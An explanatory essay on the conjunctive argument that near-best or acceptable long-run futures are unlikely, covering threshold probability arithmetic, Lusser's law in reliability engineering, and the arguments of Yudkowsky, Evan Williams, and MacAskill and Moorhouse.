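# Conjunctive thresholds and the claim that good futures are a narrow target

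## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

According to the conjunctive argument about the long-run future, a good future is unlikely even if no single requirement for it looks especially hard to meet. A good future has to go well in many separate respects at once, any of them could go badly, and the chance that all of them go well shrinks as their number grows. Philosophers have used this kind of reasoning to argue that modern societies are probably committing some grave wrong without noticing it, and that humanity will probably fall far short of the best futures within its reach.

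In one possible future, some centuries from now, nobody is poor, people say and believe what they like, and no state has gone to war for generations. Society depends on the work of digital minds, which are conscious beings that run on computers. They outnumber biological humans by thousands to one, and most of them suffer throughout their working lives with no law to protect them. Is that future acceptable?

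*The case for trying to make good futures better*, a February 2026 essay by an employee of the research organisation Forethought, describes much the same society and calls it "Omelas-like", after Ursula Le Guin's story of a happy city that keeps one child in misery. The essay argues that such a society is bad by utilitarian standards, which add up welfare, by theories based on duties and rights, and by common sense. The philosopher William MacAskill has included a version of the case in a research agenda. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a response to his 2025 essay series, quotes the agenda's question of how likely it is that a society would be close to ideal in most respects and still go morally wrong over its digital minds.

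A society could fail in this way without anyone objecting. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) raises the possibility that designers will build digital minds that never complain and even enjoy a kind of servitude that is still bad. Factory farming is the essay's present-day example of a wrong whose victims can't organise or protest. It grew from nothing in 1900 to killing more than 70 billion land animals a year by 2025, over a period when many countries extended civil rights and the vote.

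### The basic terms

A *dimension of value* is one respect in which a future can go well or badly, such as the treatment of digital minds or the distribution of power. *Complexity of Value*, a reference page on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, gives more candidates. It reproduces the philosopher William Frankena's open-ended list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, which includes health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, just distribution, freedom, peace and adventure.

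A *threshold* is the level on a dimension below which a future counts as failing on it. A *conjunctive standard* is a rule that a future is acceptable only if it clears every threshold. The word "conjunctive" comes from logic, where "A and B and C" is true only if each part is true. Driving tests work roughly this way, since a candidate who runs a red light fails even if their parking is excellent. On a conjunctive standard, no amount of wealth or peace in the imagined society can make up for its treatment of digital minds.

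*Creating Capabilities* (Nussbaum, 2011) offers a familiar standard of this type. It lists ten central capabilities, meaning real opportunities to do and be things: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with concern for other species; play; and control over one's environment. On this account, justice requires that every citizen be above a threshold on all ten, and a nation can't make up for a shortfall in one by providing more of another. People whose government violates their religious freedom have a claim against it even if they are comfortable, well fed and otherwise secure. Meeting all ten thresholds may still not be sufficient for justice.

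The *pass probability*, written p, is the chance that a future clears the threshold on a given dimension. The *joint probability*, written P, is the chance that it clears the thresholds on all n dimensions. *Independence* means that learning the results on some dimensions does not change the odds on the others. It fails when many dimensions share a *common cause*, a single factor that moves them together, such as who holds power or how developers trained an AI system.

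### The argument in premises

With these terms the argument takes the following form.

1. A future is acceptable only if it clears a minimum threshold on each of n dimensions.
2. Success on each dimension is independent of success on the rest.
3. The number of dimensions, n, is large and fixed.
4. The pass probability on each dimension is fixed and clearly below 1.
5. So the chance of an acceptable future is small.

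Independence means that the probability of passing every threshold is the product of the separate pass probabilities, which is small when many of them are clearly below 1. Because premise 1 uses "only if", clearing every threshold might not be enough to make a future acceptable, just as Nussbaum leaves open whether justice demands more than the ten capabilities. The joint probability is therefore an upper limit on the chance of an acceptable future.

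"Fixed" means that the number of dimensions stays the same even when technology raises a new moral question or a philosopher splits an old one in two, and that the odds stay the same while people learn, argue and try to do better. Both are strong assumptions. Without them, someone could still calculate P for a particular list of dimensions and set of odds, but the result would hold only for that list and those odds.

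Premise 1 is a claim about value. No forecast could settle whether great wealth makes up for the suffering of digital minds, or how well a society has to treat them to meet the minimum. Premise 3 is partly about value too, because someone has to decide what belongs on the list and whether, for example, freedom of speech and freedom of religion count as one dimension or two. The rest of premise 3 is factual. For example, no society could mistreat digital minds in 1900, because none existed. Premises 2 and 4 are factual claims about how societies develop, whether the ones that treat one group well tend to treat others well, and how often they get a given thing right.

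The odds in premise 4 depend on where the thresholds are set. Nussbaum wants constitution-makers to choose a level that is "aspirational but not utopian", one that a nation can reach with ingenuity and effort. A writer who sets every threshold close to perfection will get low odds on every dimension without any evidence about the future. So an estimate of p means little unless its author states the thresholds.

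One reason to accept premise 1 comes from a closely related idea, the *fragility of value*, which holds that losing even a small part of human values could lead to results most people would find unacceptable. In a well-known LessWrong analogy, dialling nine of the ten digits of a friend's number correctly doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. The LessWrong page on the idea gives the example of a future that preserves everything people value except novelty, so each person replays a single optimal experience forever.

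The telephone number image illustrates the thesis but does little to support it. A number with one wrong digit doesn't reach the right person because engineers designed the system that way, and whether values work the same way is the point in dispute. The opening case is also weaker support than it first appears. Most minds in the imagined society suffer, so someone who merely adds up welfare, without thresholds, could condemn it too. The case shows that one failure can ruin an otherwise good future, but premise 1 requires that failure on any listed dimension, even a minor one, could do this.

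Suppose instead that the society treats its digital minds well and falls short only on play, which is on Nussbaum's list, or on adventure, which is on Frankena's. Many people would find that future disappointing but still accept it. Nussbaum anticipates this sort of challenge and answers it for play by pointing to women who work a full day at a job and then do all the housework and care at home, a burden that also cuts them off from health, friendship and politics. That argument has some force, but it covers only play, and the other items need their own arguments. Premises 1 and 3 are therefore somewhat in tension, because adding items to the list makes it easier to say that n is large but harder to believe that a failure on any one item would make the whole future unacceptable.

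### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

"A good future is unlikely" can mean that an acceptable future is unlikely, that a near-best future is unlikely, or that the expected value of the future is low. The numbered premises lead only to the first claim, while much of the recent writing is about the other two. Someone can accept any one of the three and reject the others.

To compare possible futures, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) uses a scale on which the total extinction of Earth-originating life has a value of 0 and a "best feasible future" has a value of 1. The best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of a person's probability distribution over value, so that person assigns only a 1 in 10,000 chance to anything better. A *eutopia* is a future close to the best that could be achieved, and a *mostly-great future* is one that captures most of the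 achievable value. *Expected value* is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by probability.

An acceptable future can fall far short of a near-best one. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) suggests that people asked to picture utopia may describe a society like today's with its worst flaws removed and plenty of what people now want. On the series' view, that common-sense utopia might still capture only a small fraction of what is possible. MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, compares it with Cockaigne, the medieval fantasy of a land where everyone stays young and can eat as much as they like. A rich country today might look like Cockaigne to a medieval peasant, but it is nowhere near a perfect society.

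Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the series' essays with MacAskill, says in the April 2026 *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that a world worth a tiny fraction of the best feasible future need not be miserable or barren. Moorhouse says its joy, freedom and discovery would be real and could far exceed all the good humanity has enjoyed so far. Someone could therefore consistently think that an acceptable future is quite likely and a near-best one very unlikely.

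Near-best futures are often called a *narrow target*, meaning a set of outcomes that is unlikely if nobody aims at it. *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. People might aim at and reach a near-best future in the same way, so the narrowness of the target doesn't show that they are unlikely to hit it.

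The expected value of the future depends on both the chance of a near-best future and how good the other possible futures are. *The case for trying to make good futures better* uses a simple model in which, if humanity survives, there is a 10% chance of a near-best future and every other future is 1% as good. If a near-best future has a value of 1, the expected value given survival is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.11. If the other futures were instead 60% as good, the expected value would rise to 0.64, even though the chance of a near-best future would still be 10%.

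Two published estimates are easy to mistake for estimates of the same quantity. That essay puts the probability of a near-best future at about one in ten. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be, then at about 10%, and by the time of *Convergence and Compromise* at 5–10%. Because the first estimate is a probability and the second is an average, they would be close only if futures that miss the target are worth very little.

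Suppose that only one future in twenty is acceptable, meaning that it clears every threshold. If failing on any dimension makes a future worthless, the expected value can't be higher than 0.05. But a conjunctive standard can still give failed futures some value. Nussbaum holds that when every available choice wrongs somebody, one choice can still be clearly better than another, and it seems reasonable to say the same of futures that fail. If the nineteen failures are worth 0.6 on average, they contribute 0.57 to the expected value, though the chance of an acceptable future is still one in twenty.

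Futures that fail a threshold can also have negative value. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* gives the examples of futures that spread suffering wildlife across the universe or punish wrongdoers excessively. If such futures are likely enough, the overall expected value could be negative even though the futures that clear every threshold are very good.

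## Calculating the chance that every threshold is cleared

### From the chain rule to pⁿ

Suppose a future is acceptable only if it clears thresholds on peace, freedom and the treatment of digital minds. A forecaster thinks 900 in every 1,000 possible futures clear the threshold for peace. Of those 900, 95% also clear the threshold for freedom, which leaves 855. Of those 855, 60% treat digital minds well enough, which leaves 513. On these estimates, the chance that a future clears all three thresholds is 51.3%.

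The forecaster has used the chain rule of probability. If A₁ is the event that a future passes on the first dimension, A₂ the event that it passes on the second, and so on up to Aₙ, then

P(all) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × P(A₃ given A₁ and A₂) × … × P(Aₙ given all the others).

Each factor after the first is a conditional probability, here the share of futures that pass on one dimension among those that passed on all the earlier ones. The rule holds however closely the dimensions are connected and in any order. If the forecaster started with digital minds and finished with peace, the separate factors would probably change, but the product would still be 51.3%.

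Drawing cards shows how independence affects the chance of several things all happening. The chance of drawing four aces in a row from a full pack, without putting any back, is 4/52 × 3/51 × 2/50 × 1/49, or 1 in 270,725, because each ace drawn leaves fewer behind. If the player puts each card back and reshuffles, the draws are independent, so the chance of an ace is 4/52 every time, whatever came before. The chance of four aces then rises to (4/52)⁴, or 1 in 28,561.

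If the dimensions of value are independent, passing on peace likewise tells the forecaster nothing about freedom, so P(A₂ given A₁) is simply P(A₂). The conditions drop out of every factor, and the joint probability is the product of the separate pass probabilities:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

If the thresholds are independent, the probability P of clearing all n of them is the product of their individual pass probabilities. If each pass probability equals p, then P = pⁿ. Without independence, P can be higher or lower than the product.

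### How fast the joint probability falls

The table gives pⁿ for a range of odds and numbers of dimensions. The last column shows how many dimensions it takes to halve P.

| Pass probability p | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 100 | Dimensions that halve P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 0.1% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10³⁰ | 1 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% | 0.003% | 6.6 |
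| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 36% | 7.7% | 0.6% | 13.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 37% | 69 |

A long list of dimensions doesn't by itself make an acceptable future unlikely. With 50 dimensions and a 0.99 probability of passing each, the chance of clearing every threshold is better than even, but it falls to about 1 in 200 if the probability of passing each is 0.9.

To find the halving number, call it h, set pʰ equal to 1/2 and take logarithms of both sides. This gives h × ln p = −ln 2, and so

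h = ln 2 / (−ln p).

When p is close to 1, the halving number h is roughly 70 divided by the percentage chance of failure on each dimension. A 1% chance of failure gives a halving number of about 70, and 5% gives about 14. Savers use the same rule to estimate how long their money takes to double.

Doubling the number of dimensions squares the joint probability, so ten dimensions at 0.9 give 35% and twenty give 12%. Radioactive decay follows the same pattern over time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) applied it to AI agents, which fail more often on longer tasks. He suggested that an agent might have a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would then have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

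This simple curve fitted the results of early-2025 models on 170 tasks fairly well, but Ord later gave it up. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), he now thinks the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern even if the rate within each task were constant. So it can be hard to tell whether pⁿ is the right formula even when researchers can count successes and failures, and nobody has a comparable set of long-run futures to count.

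### How high the odds on each dimension must be

The same formula gives the pass probability needed on each dimension for an even chance of clearing every threshold, which is 0.5 to the power 1/n. That is 87.1% for five dimensions, 93.3% for ten, 96.6% for twenty, 98.6% for fifty and 99.3% for a hundred. The tolerable chance of failure on each dimension is roughly inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, falling from 6.7% with ten to 0.7% with a hundred.

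One way to check a pessimistic conclusion is to work out the pass probability it implies for each dimension. Suppose someone takes Nussbaum's ten capabilities as the full list of dimensions and concludes that only one future in twenty is acceptable. If the capabilities are independent and equally likely to pass, this implies a pass probability of only about 74% for each. Someone who finds that too low, and would say 90%, should put the joint probability at about 35%. Getting down to one in twenty would take 29 dimensions at 90% each, or 299 at 99% each.

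### When the odds differ from one dimension to another

A quantity declines geometrically, in the strict sense, if it shrinks by the same factor at every step. The joint probability P does this only when the pass probabilities are equal. When they differ, each new dimension multiplies P by its own p, so some dimensions may barely reduce P while others reduce it a lot.

The geometric mean can still summarise unequal pass probabilities in a single number. It is the nth root of the product of all n probabilities, so raising it to the power n gives P exactly. Doing the same with the ordinary average generally gives an answer that is too high. If nine dimensions have a pass probability of 0.99 and one has 0.1, the ordinary average is about 0.9, which would suggest a joint probability of 35%. The true figure is 0.99⁹ × 0.1, or about 9%, and the geometric mean is only 0.79. For any given ordinary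 average, P is highest when all the probabilities are equal.

One very low pass probability can therefore matter more than a long list of fairly high ones. Twenty dimensions at 0.9 multiply P by about 0.12, while one dimension at 0.1 multiplies it by 0.10. If a forecaster thinks humanity has only a one in ten chance of treating digital minds acceptably, the joint probability can't exceed one in ten, however high the other pass probabilities are. This limit holds even if the dimensions aren't independent, because every future that clears all the thresholds also clears the hardest one.

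An argument whose conclusion depends mostly on one very low estimate isn't really conjunctive, even if the calculation multiplies twenty estimates. The evidence for that one estimate then matters far more than the number of estimates.

### How sensitive the result is to small changes

Because ln P = n × ln p, a small proportional change in every pass probability changes P by about n times that proportion. Raising each p by 1% of its value, for example from 0.9 to 0.909, multiplies P by 1.01ⁿ. With ten dimensions, P rises by 10.5%, close to the approximate figure of 10%. The approximation becomes less accurate as n grows because the increases compound. P rises by 64% rather than 50% with fifty dimensions, and by 170% rather than 100% with a hundred.

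These relative gains are large, but they may start from a very low base. With fifty dimensions each at 0.9, the 64% gain raises P from about 0.5% to 0.85%.

Small errors in the pass probability compound, just as small improvements do. Two forecasters who agree that there are fifty independent dimensions, but put the pass probability for each dimension at 0.9 and 0.95, will get joint probabilities of 0.5% and 7.7%, which differ by a factor of about fifteen. It is hard to imagine what evidence could show whether societies protect religious freedom in 90% or 95% of possible long-run futures, so a precise value of P for a long list deserves little trust even if the model is right.

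### The chance of at least one failure

If a future has an independent chance p of clearing each of n thresholds, its chance of failing at least one is 1 − pⁿ. This formula suits arguments that a society is probably doing something badly wrong without knowing what, such as the philosopher Evan Williams's argument about 15 propositions. The chance of at least one failure is 63% with 100 thresholds and a 1% chance of failing each, and 65% with ten thresholds and a 10% chance of failing each. Both cases average one failure, and as the number of thresholds grows with that average held fixed, the chance of at least one failure approaches about 63%.

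The chance of failing on at least one dimension is at most the sum of the failure chances on each, whether or not the failures are independent. If the failure chance is 5% on the first dimension and halves with each one after that, the sum never reaches 10%, so the chance of clearing every threshold stays above 90% however many dimensions there are. Premise 4 of the argument, that the chance of passing on each dimension is clearly below 1, rules out such a case.

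A future that is very likely to miss at least one threshold can also be expected to clear most of them. With fifty dimensions at 0.9, a future clears 45 thresholds on average, but its chance of clearing all fifty is only about 0.5%. If an acceptable future could miss up to five of the fifty, the chance of an acceptable future would be about 62%. Engineers make similar calculations for systems that can tolerate a few broken parts. The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) gives the example of an air traffic control system with four displays that each work with probability 0.9. All four work 66% of the time, but at least three work 95% of the time. Much of the pessimism in pⁿ thus comes from premise 1's requirement that every threshold be cleared.

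### Lusser's law

Engineers call the product formula Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, who worked on Germany's V-1 flying bomb during the Second World War. According to *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994), the first ten V-1s all exploded on the launch pad or came down too soon in the English Channel, even though their builders had tried to use high-quality parts. Lusser worked out that, under certain assumptions, the reliability of a system that needs all of its components is the product of their reliabilities, so a missile made of many good parts can still be unreliable.

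Lusser may not have been the first to see this. The Department of Defense handbook traces the idea to Eric Pieruschka, who reasoned that if one element survives with probability 1/x, n identical elements all survive with probability (1/x)ⁿ. Jones (2015), in *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions*, also reports that Lusser probably built on a colleague's earlier V-1 work. The V-1 was the rival of Wernher von Braun's V-2, as Jones says, although the handbook and Høyland and Rausand both place the V-1 under von Braun.

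The formula itself is not in doubt. The handbook applies it to a "series" system, which fails if any component fails. In its example, a system has 400 components that are each 99% reliable. The system's reliability is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or 0.018, so engineers should expect 982 out of 1,000 such systems to fail. The handbook assumes independence, as premise 2 does. It says that this assumption usually holds for practical purposes, and that engineers must otherwise use conditional probabilities, as in the chain rule.

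By the early 1950s, American missile engineers were using this arithmetic to set reliability targets. *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems* (Carhart, 1952) started from the 5% abort rate generally accepted for piloted aircraft. To match it, a missile with five major components would need each to be 99% reliable, and one with fifty smaller components would need each to be 99.9% reliable.

Real missiles had far more than fifty parts, and some became fairly reliable anyway. According to Carhart, the V-2 had about 30,000 parts. Only two of the first eighteen V-2s succeeded, but by the time Germany was firing them at London and Antwerp, 75 or 80% did. If every part had been essential and had failed independently, a 75% success rate would mean that each part failed only about once in 100,000 flights. Engineers raised the success rate over years of testing, and they made about 62,000 changes during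 production.

Engineers can also install spares. In Carhart's example, a missile's guidance system works 75% of the time. If the missile carries two such systems and needs only one, both fail 1 time in 16, so guidance works about 94% of the time. Under a conjunctive standard, one dimension can't serve as a spare for another, but a society could still raise its chance of passing on a single dimension by protecting it in several ways, such as having both courts and a free press to defend religious freedom.

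The law's best-known failed forecast concerned the Apollo programme. According to Jones, who takes the story partly from Wikipedia, Lusser calculated that von Braun's plans for reaching the Moon would fail, announced this and went home to Germany. The story may be embellished, but NASA's own guide to probabilistic risk assessment also describes early estimates of the chance of a successful round trip to the Moon as "disappointingly low (and suspect)". The estimates so discouraged the agency that it did little more such analysis for about two decades. Apollo 11 landed at the first attempt in 1969, and six of the seven crews that set out to land on the Moon did so.

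Jones blames the low estimates on conservative failure rates for the components. Overestimating the failure rate of a single part has little effect, but the product formula compounds the error across all of them. If a spacecraft has 1,000 essential parts that each fail independently once in 10,000 missions, it will succeed about 90% of the time. An engineer who cautiously assumes that each part fails once in 1,000 missions will estimate a 37% chance of success.

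## Where the argument has been used

Engineers can find out how often a part fails by testing many copies. Writers who apply similar reasoning to ethics can't test moral beliefs or civilisations this way, so they have to get their odds elsewhere or do without them.

### Yudkowsky on the fragility of value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and writes about the dangers of advanced AI, made the case for a narrow target without using conjunctive thresholds. He argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. He was answering people who would happily leave the future to minds unlike ours because they assume such minds would find value in pursuits of their own. Yudkowsky has no objection to strange beings with incomprehensible pleasures,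 and expects a good future to be full of them. But he thinks minds without human values would produce something dull, such as a universe full of paperclips.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a future that lacks only novelty, because the mind in charge never gets bored. In another, a mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. In a third, the mind makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he isn't sure this last mind is possible.

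Yudkowsky uses the example of boredom to argue that a powerful mind would not necessarily notice that it was missing a human value. An agent trying to maximise some quantity explores only as much as it needs to find a good option, then repeats the best one it has found. Humans want novelty for its own sake because evolution happened to make them that way. A mind with a different origin would have no reason to share the desire or to see its absence as a mistake.

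Yudkowsky's claim is narrower than the word "fragile" suggests. He writes that some losses would leave part of the value intact, but that more than one possible "single blow" would destroy all of it. Two such single points of failure would be enough to make his claim true. In another post, *In Praise of Boredom*, he lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as three things and says that losing any one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value, though he calls any such short list a fool's errand. He adds that if aliens had evolved just those three, humans might want to be friends with them. That suggests a future could lack many other human values and still be worth a good deal.

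Yudkowsky's argument supports premise 1, that a future must clear every threshold, only for a few dimensions. It also contains no probability calculation. Showing that a value is necessary doesn't show how likely it is to go missing, and he doesn't estimate that likelihood for any value, count the values or multiply anything. The words "very high probability" appear once, where he predicts how dull the future will be if it doesn't inherit human values.

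Multiplying separate odds would also fit Yudkowsky's argument badly. In his examples, a mind's goals determine how the future goes on every dimension, so the dimensions share a common cause. A mind that inherited all human values would preserve novelty, contact with reality and conscious experience, while one that inherited none would probably lose all three. The minds that lack exactly one value are thought experiments about what that value is worth, and he doesn't present them as the most likely failures.

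Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, notes that these examples are rather specific ways of getting values slightly wrong. Yudkowsky has at times made a more general claim, that even small changes to an exact specification of worthwhile happiness would quickly destroy most of the value. The closest thing to a formal argument for this that Carlsmith has seen is called extremal Goodhart. Among familiar outcomes, the ones that best satisfy a slightly wrong goal also tend to be good by human standards. A very powerful AI would search a far larger range of outcomes, where this correlation might not hold. The outcome that best satisfied the AI's goal might then be no better for humans than one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, because its defenders still need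 to explain when and why the correlation would fail.

Carlsmith also has friends who endorse values that Yudkowsky treats as ruinous. They would accept endless repetition of a perfect experience, or life in a machine that supplied one, so a future without novelty could meet the threshold on every dimension they care about. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky suggests, people who disagree about such things could ruin the future by one another's standards, even without AI.

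### Williams on undiscovered moral catastrophes

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), Evan Williams applies the argument to the present, using numbers. He asks how likely it is that liberal Western societies, particularly the United States, are unknowingly doing something terrible. He counts a wrong as a moral catastrophe if it is serious, large in scale, and the responsibility of many members of society. The harm has to be closer to death or slavery than to insult or inconvenience. For scale, he has in mind about a million victims a year, roughly the rate at which the Nazis murdered Jews during the Holocaust, or something morally comparable.

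Williams offers two arguments that such a catastrophe is probably under way. The "Inductive Worry" is that nearly every past society had grave moral blind spots. The Romans, for example, thought themselves civilised for having abolished human sacrifice, while they kept slaves and crucified people. The "Disjunctive Worry" restates the conjunctive argument in terms of failure. Williams cites Aristotle's remark that there are many ways to fail and only one to succeed. Because any one error is enough for a catastrophe, a catastrophe can be likely even if each possible error is unlikely.

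He asks readers to set aside the wrongs they already recognise and imagine that all their favourite political causes have won. Even then, he argues, their ideal society could be making any of seven kinds of mistake:

- It could be wrong about who has moral standing, for instance if aborting a fetus is as serious as murdering an adult.
- It could be wrong about what harms people. Williams mentions Richard Dawkins's view that religious indoctrination can damage children badly enough to count as abuse.
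- It could neglect duties other than avoiding harm. If keeping promises matters as much as not hurting people, the more than 800,000 American couples who divorce each year may be doing something very wrong.
- It could strike the wrong balance between different people's interests, or between those interests and freedom, as in disputes over affirmative action and taxation.
- It could respond badly to injustice. At least 1.5 million people in American prisons would be free if the country's incarceration rate were as low as that of the UK, Canada or Mexico.
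- It could ignore suffering that it has a duty to relieve, such as that of the more than a billion people who live in desperate poverty or under terrible oppression.
- It could do too little for future generations, or try to help them in the wrong way.

A society can also go wrong in opposite directions on a single issue, for example by punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently. Williams discusses moral standing in detail. If fetuses have a full right to life, the United States had tolerated the equivalent of about a million murders a year for four decades. If consciousness is what matters, and a pig has a hundredth as much of it as a human, then killing 100 million pigs a year is comparable to killing a million people. If neither fetuses nor animals matter, the culture may still have wrongly taught women who become pregnant by accident that they ought to raise the child, which about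 a million do each year, often greatly disrupting their plans.

That last case is weaker than the other two, because it assumes that many of these women would have chosen differently without the cultural pressure. But it shows that a society isn't safe just because it takes a permissive view of both abortion and meat. There may also be mistakes that almost nobody has considered. For example, Williams raises the possibility that each human brain contains a second, subordinate consciousness, which would mean there are 300 million unnoticed slaves in America.

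Williams imagines someone who is 95% confident in each of 15 independent propositions, for example that legal abortion is not a moral catastrophe, or that the high incarceration rate is not. This person's confidence that all 15 are true should be 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. They can therefore be confident in each policy and still think there is a 54% chance that at least one is catastrophically wrong.

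Williams calls these figures "very conservative". He suspects that a full list would have far more than 15 items, and he says some of the errors are much more likely than 5%. He adds that many of the errors are mutually exclusive rather than independent. Either 30 propositions at 95% confidence or 15 at 90% would reduce the chance of no catastrophe to about 21%.

Mutual exclusion has much less effect if only opposite errors on the same issue exclude each other. If punishment has a 5% chance of being catastrophically harsh and a 5% chance of being catastrophically lenient, the chance that it is neither is 90%, compared with 90.25% if the two errors were independent. Grouping 14 of the 15 propositions into seven such pairs lowers the joint probability only from 46.3% to 45.4%.

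Williams thinks the argument can be avoided only if there is a systematic reason why moral catastrophes can't happen, which would rule out all the possible errors at once. His example is moral non-realism, the view that there are no objective moral facts for a society to get wrong. He rejects it because he thinks even a Nazi who sincerely believed in the cause was doing something terrible.

Such a reason can matter even to someone who isn't certain of it. A reader might think there is a 20% chance that non-realism is true and be 95% confident overall in each of the 15 propositions. If the propositions are independent whenever realism is true, this reader's confidence that there is no catastrophe is just over 50%. That is only slightly higher than 46%, but it reverses the conclusion that a catastrophe is more likely than not.

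Less sweeping reasons could also rule out several errors together. The items on world poverty and future generations both depend partly on how much people must sacrifice for strangers. Anyone confident that morality demands little sacrifice has a reason to dismiss both, so the two aren't independent. Connections like this can raise the joint probability above 46% even if moral catastrophes are possible.

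Premise 1 is easier for Williams to defend than for someone whose list includes play or adventure, because every item on his list would by definition be a catastrophe. He doesn't need to argue that minor failures are intolerable. But his standard is also easier to meet, and readers may reasonably be more than 95% confident that a given practice isn't comparable to mass killing. If they are 99% confident about each one, the chance that all 15 practices pass is 86%.

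### Moorhouse and MacAskill on near-best futures

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill applied a much more demanding standard in "No Easy Eutopia" (August 2025). The essay is part of the *Better Futures* series, which argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives deserves roughly as much priority as ensuring its survival. Their next essay, "Convergence and Compromise" (Forethought), restates the earlier essay's conclusion that only a narrow range of likely futures would capture most of the achievable value, unless people make serious, coordinated efforts to bring about the best outcomes.

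In section 4.2 of Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill describes a model that he says he and Moorhouse "suggested". In it, the value of the future is "the product of how well we do on a number of different challenges", and performance on each challenge is independent. He draws lessons that apply if the model is roughly accurate. A comment under *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, apparently also by MacAskill, refers to "many dimensions" instead of challenges. Neither description gives a number.

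The model is only one of the essay's arguments. Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, counts five reasons for thinking that the best futures are a narrow target. Besides the product of factors, they are:

- An ongoing moral catastrophe, of the kind that most past societies had, could cost the future a great deal of its value.
- Turning Earth into a paradise but never settling the rest of the reachable universe could waste most of what is possible.
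- Society could make many different mistakes, for example about how many people to create, how to treat digital beings or what makes a life go well.
- People may think a near-best future is easy to achieve, but if they lived in one they might see how much better it could still be.

The first and third of these closely resemble Williams's two worries. Someone could reject the product model and still find the conclusion plausible on the other four grounds.

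Brobin illustrates the product model with ten factors that each score 0.9, which multiply to 0.35. In this model, a future that is certain to score 0.9 on every factor is worth 35% as much as the best one, although it doesn't clearly fail on any of them. If there are instead ten independent thresholds, each with a 0.9 chance of being passed, 0.35 is the chance of passing them all.

Brobin also reports an analogy with individual lives: chronic pain can greatly reduce the wellbeing of a person whose life is otherwise good. The analogy makes it plausible that one bad factor can spoil several good ones. It gives less support to the idea that many small shortfalls compound, because few people would say that ten minor complaints leave someone with a third of the wellbeing they could have had.

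*The case for trying to make good futures better*, a response to the series, returns the argument to a conjunctive standard, on which a near-best future requires the right answer to every important moral question. But its estimate of about one in ten reflects the chance that people will defer to superintelligent AIs that are better than humans at moral philosophy, and doesn't come from multiplying the odds on each question. Those AIs could settle many moral questions together, so the estimate rests on the kind of common cause that premise 2 rules out.

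Another response suggests that if there are hundreds of factors, the expected value of the future could be around 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best one. It argues that MacAskill has understated what follows from his own model, because improving the future would then matter far more than surviving, even if improvement were extremely difficult. The figure depends heavily on the factors' scores as well as their number. If independent factors average 0.9, reaching 10⁻²⁰ takes about 437 of them. Two hundred factors that average 0.99 would leave an expected value of 13%. MacAskill's own estimate of 5–10% is what 22 to 28 factors would give at an average of 0.9, so he evidently doesn't picture the future as hundreds of independent factors averaging 0.9.

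The same response objects that factors between 0 and 1 can't multiply to a negative number, although some futures could be worse than extinction. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse explains that the series set negative futures aside to keep its argument focused. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't regard such futures as very unlikely or safe to ignore.

MacAskill uses the model mainly to argue that, if it is roughly right, actions that improve many factors at once are especially valuable. He suggests that giving responsible people more influence during the development of advanced AI may be one such action. In *How to Make the Future Better* he adds that making the factors more correlated could raise the expected value of the future without improving the average result on any of them. One way to do this would be to let a single decision-maker settle all the important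 questions, though he warns against seeking power for oneself on these grounds. He therefore treats independence as something people could change, rather than as a fixed condition, as in premise 2.

### How the three arguments differ

| | Yudkowsky | Williams | Moorhouse and MacAskill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as failure | Losing a value without which the future is nearly worthless | Committing a catastrophic wrong | No fixed cut-off; any shortfall lowers the total |
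| What n counts | No count, only examples of essential values | Possible catastrophic mistakes | Challenges that society can handle well or badly |
| What the odds express | No numerical odds | Confidence that existing practices are not catastrophically wrong | How well society will perform |

Williams measures failure in absolute terms, while Moorhouse and MacAskill measure it against the best humanity could achieve. By Williams's definition, a wrong with a million victims a year would be a catastrophe both in a country of 300 million people and in a civilisation of many trillions, where it might barely affect the total value. A just and peaceful Earth that never settled space could avoid all of Williams's catastrophes and still achieve only a tiny fraction of what was possible. His 46% is therefore neither an estimate of the chance of a near-best future nor an upper limit on it.

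The pass probability and the number of dimensions have to come from the same way of counting errors. Williams treats punishing too harshly and punishing too leniently as separate possible errors. A product model could cover both with a single score for criminal justice, which would fall if society erred in either direction. Ten issues with two opposite errors each would then give n = 20 on Williams's count and n = 10 on the other. If each error has a 5% chance, the chance of passing on everything is 36% with twenty propositions at 95% and 35% with ten issues at 90%. Combining the ten issues from one count with the 95% from the other would wrongly give 60%.

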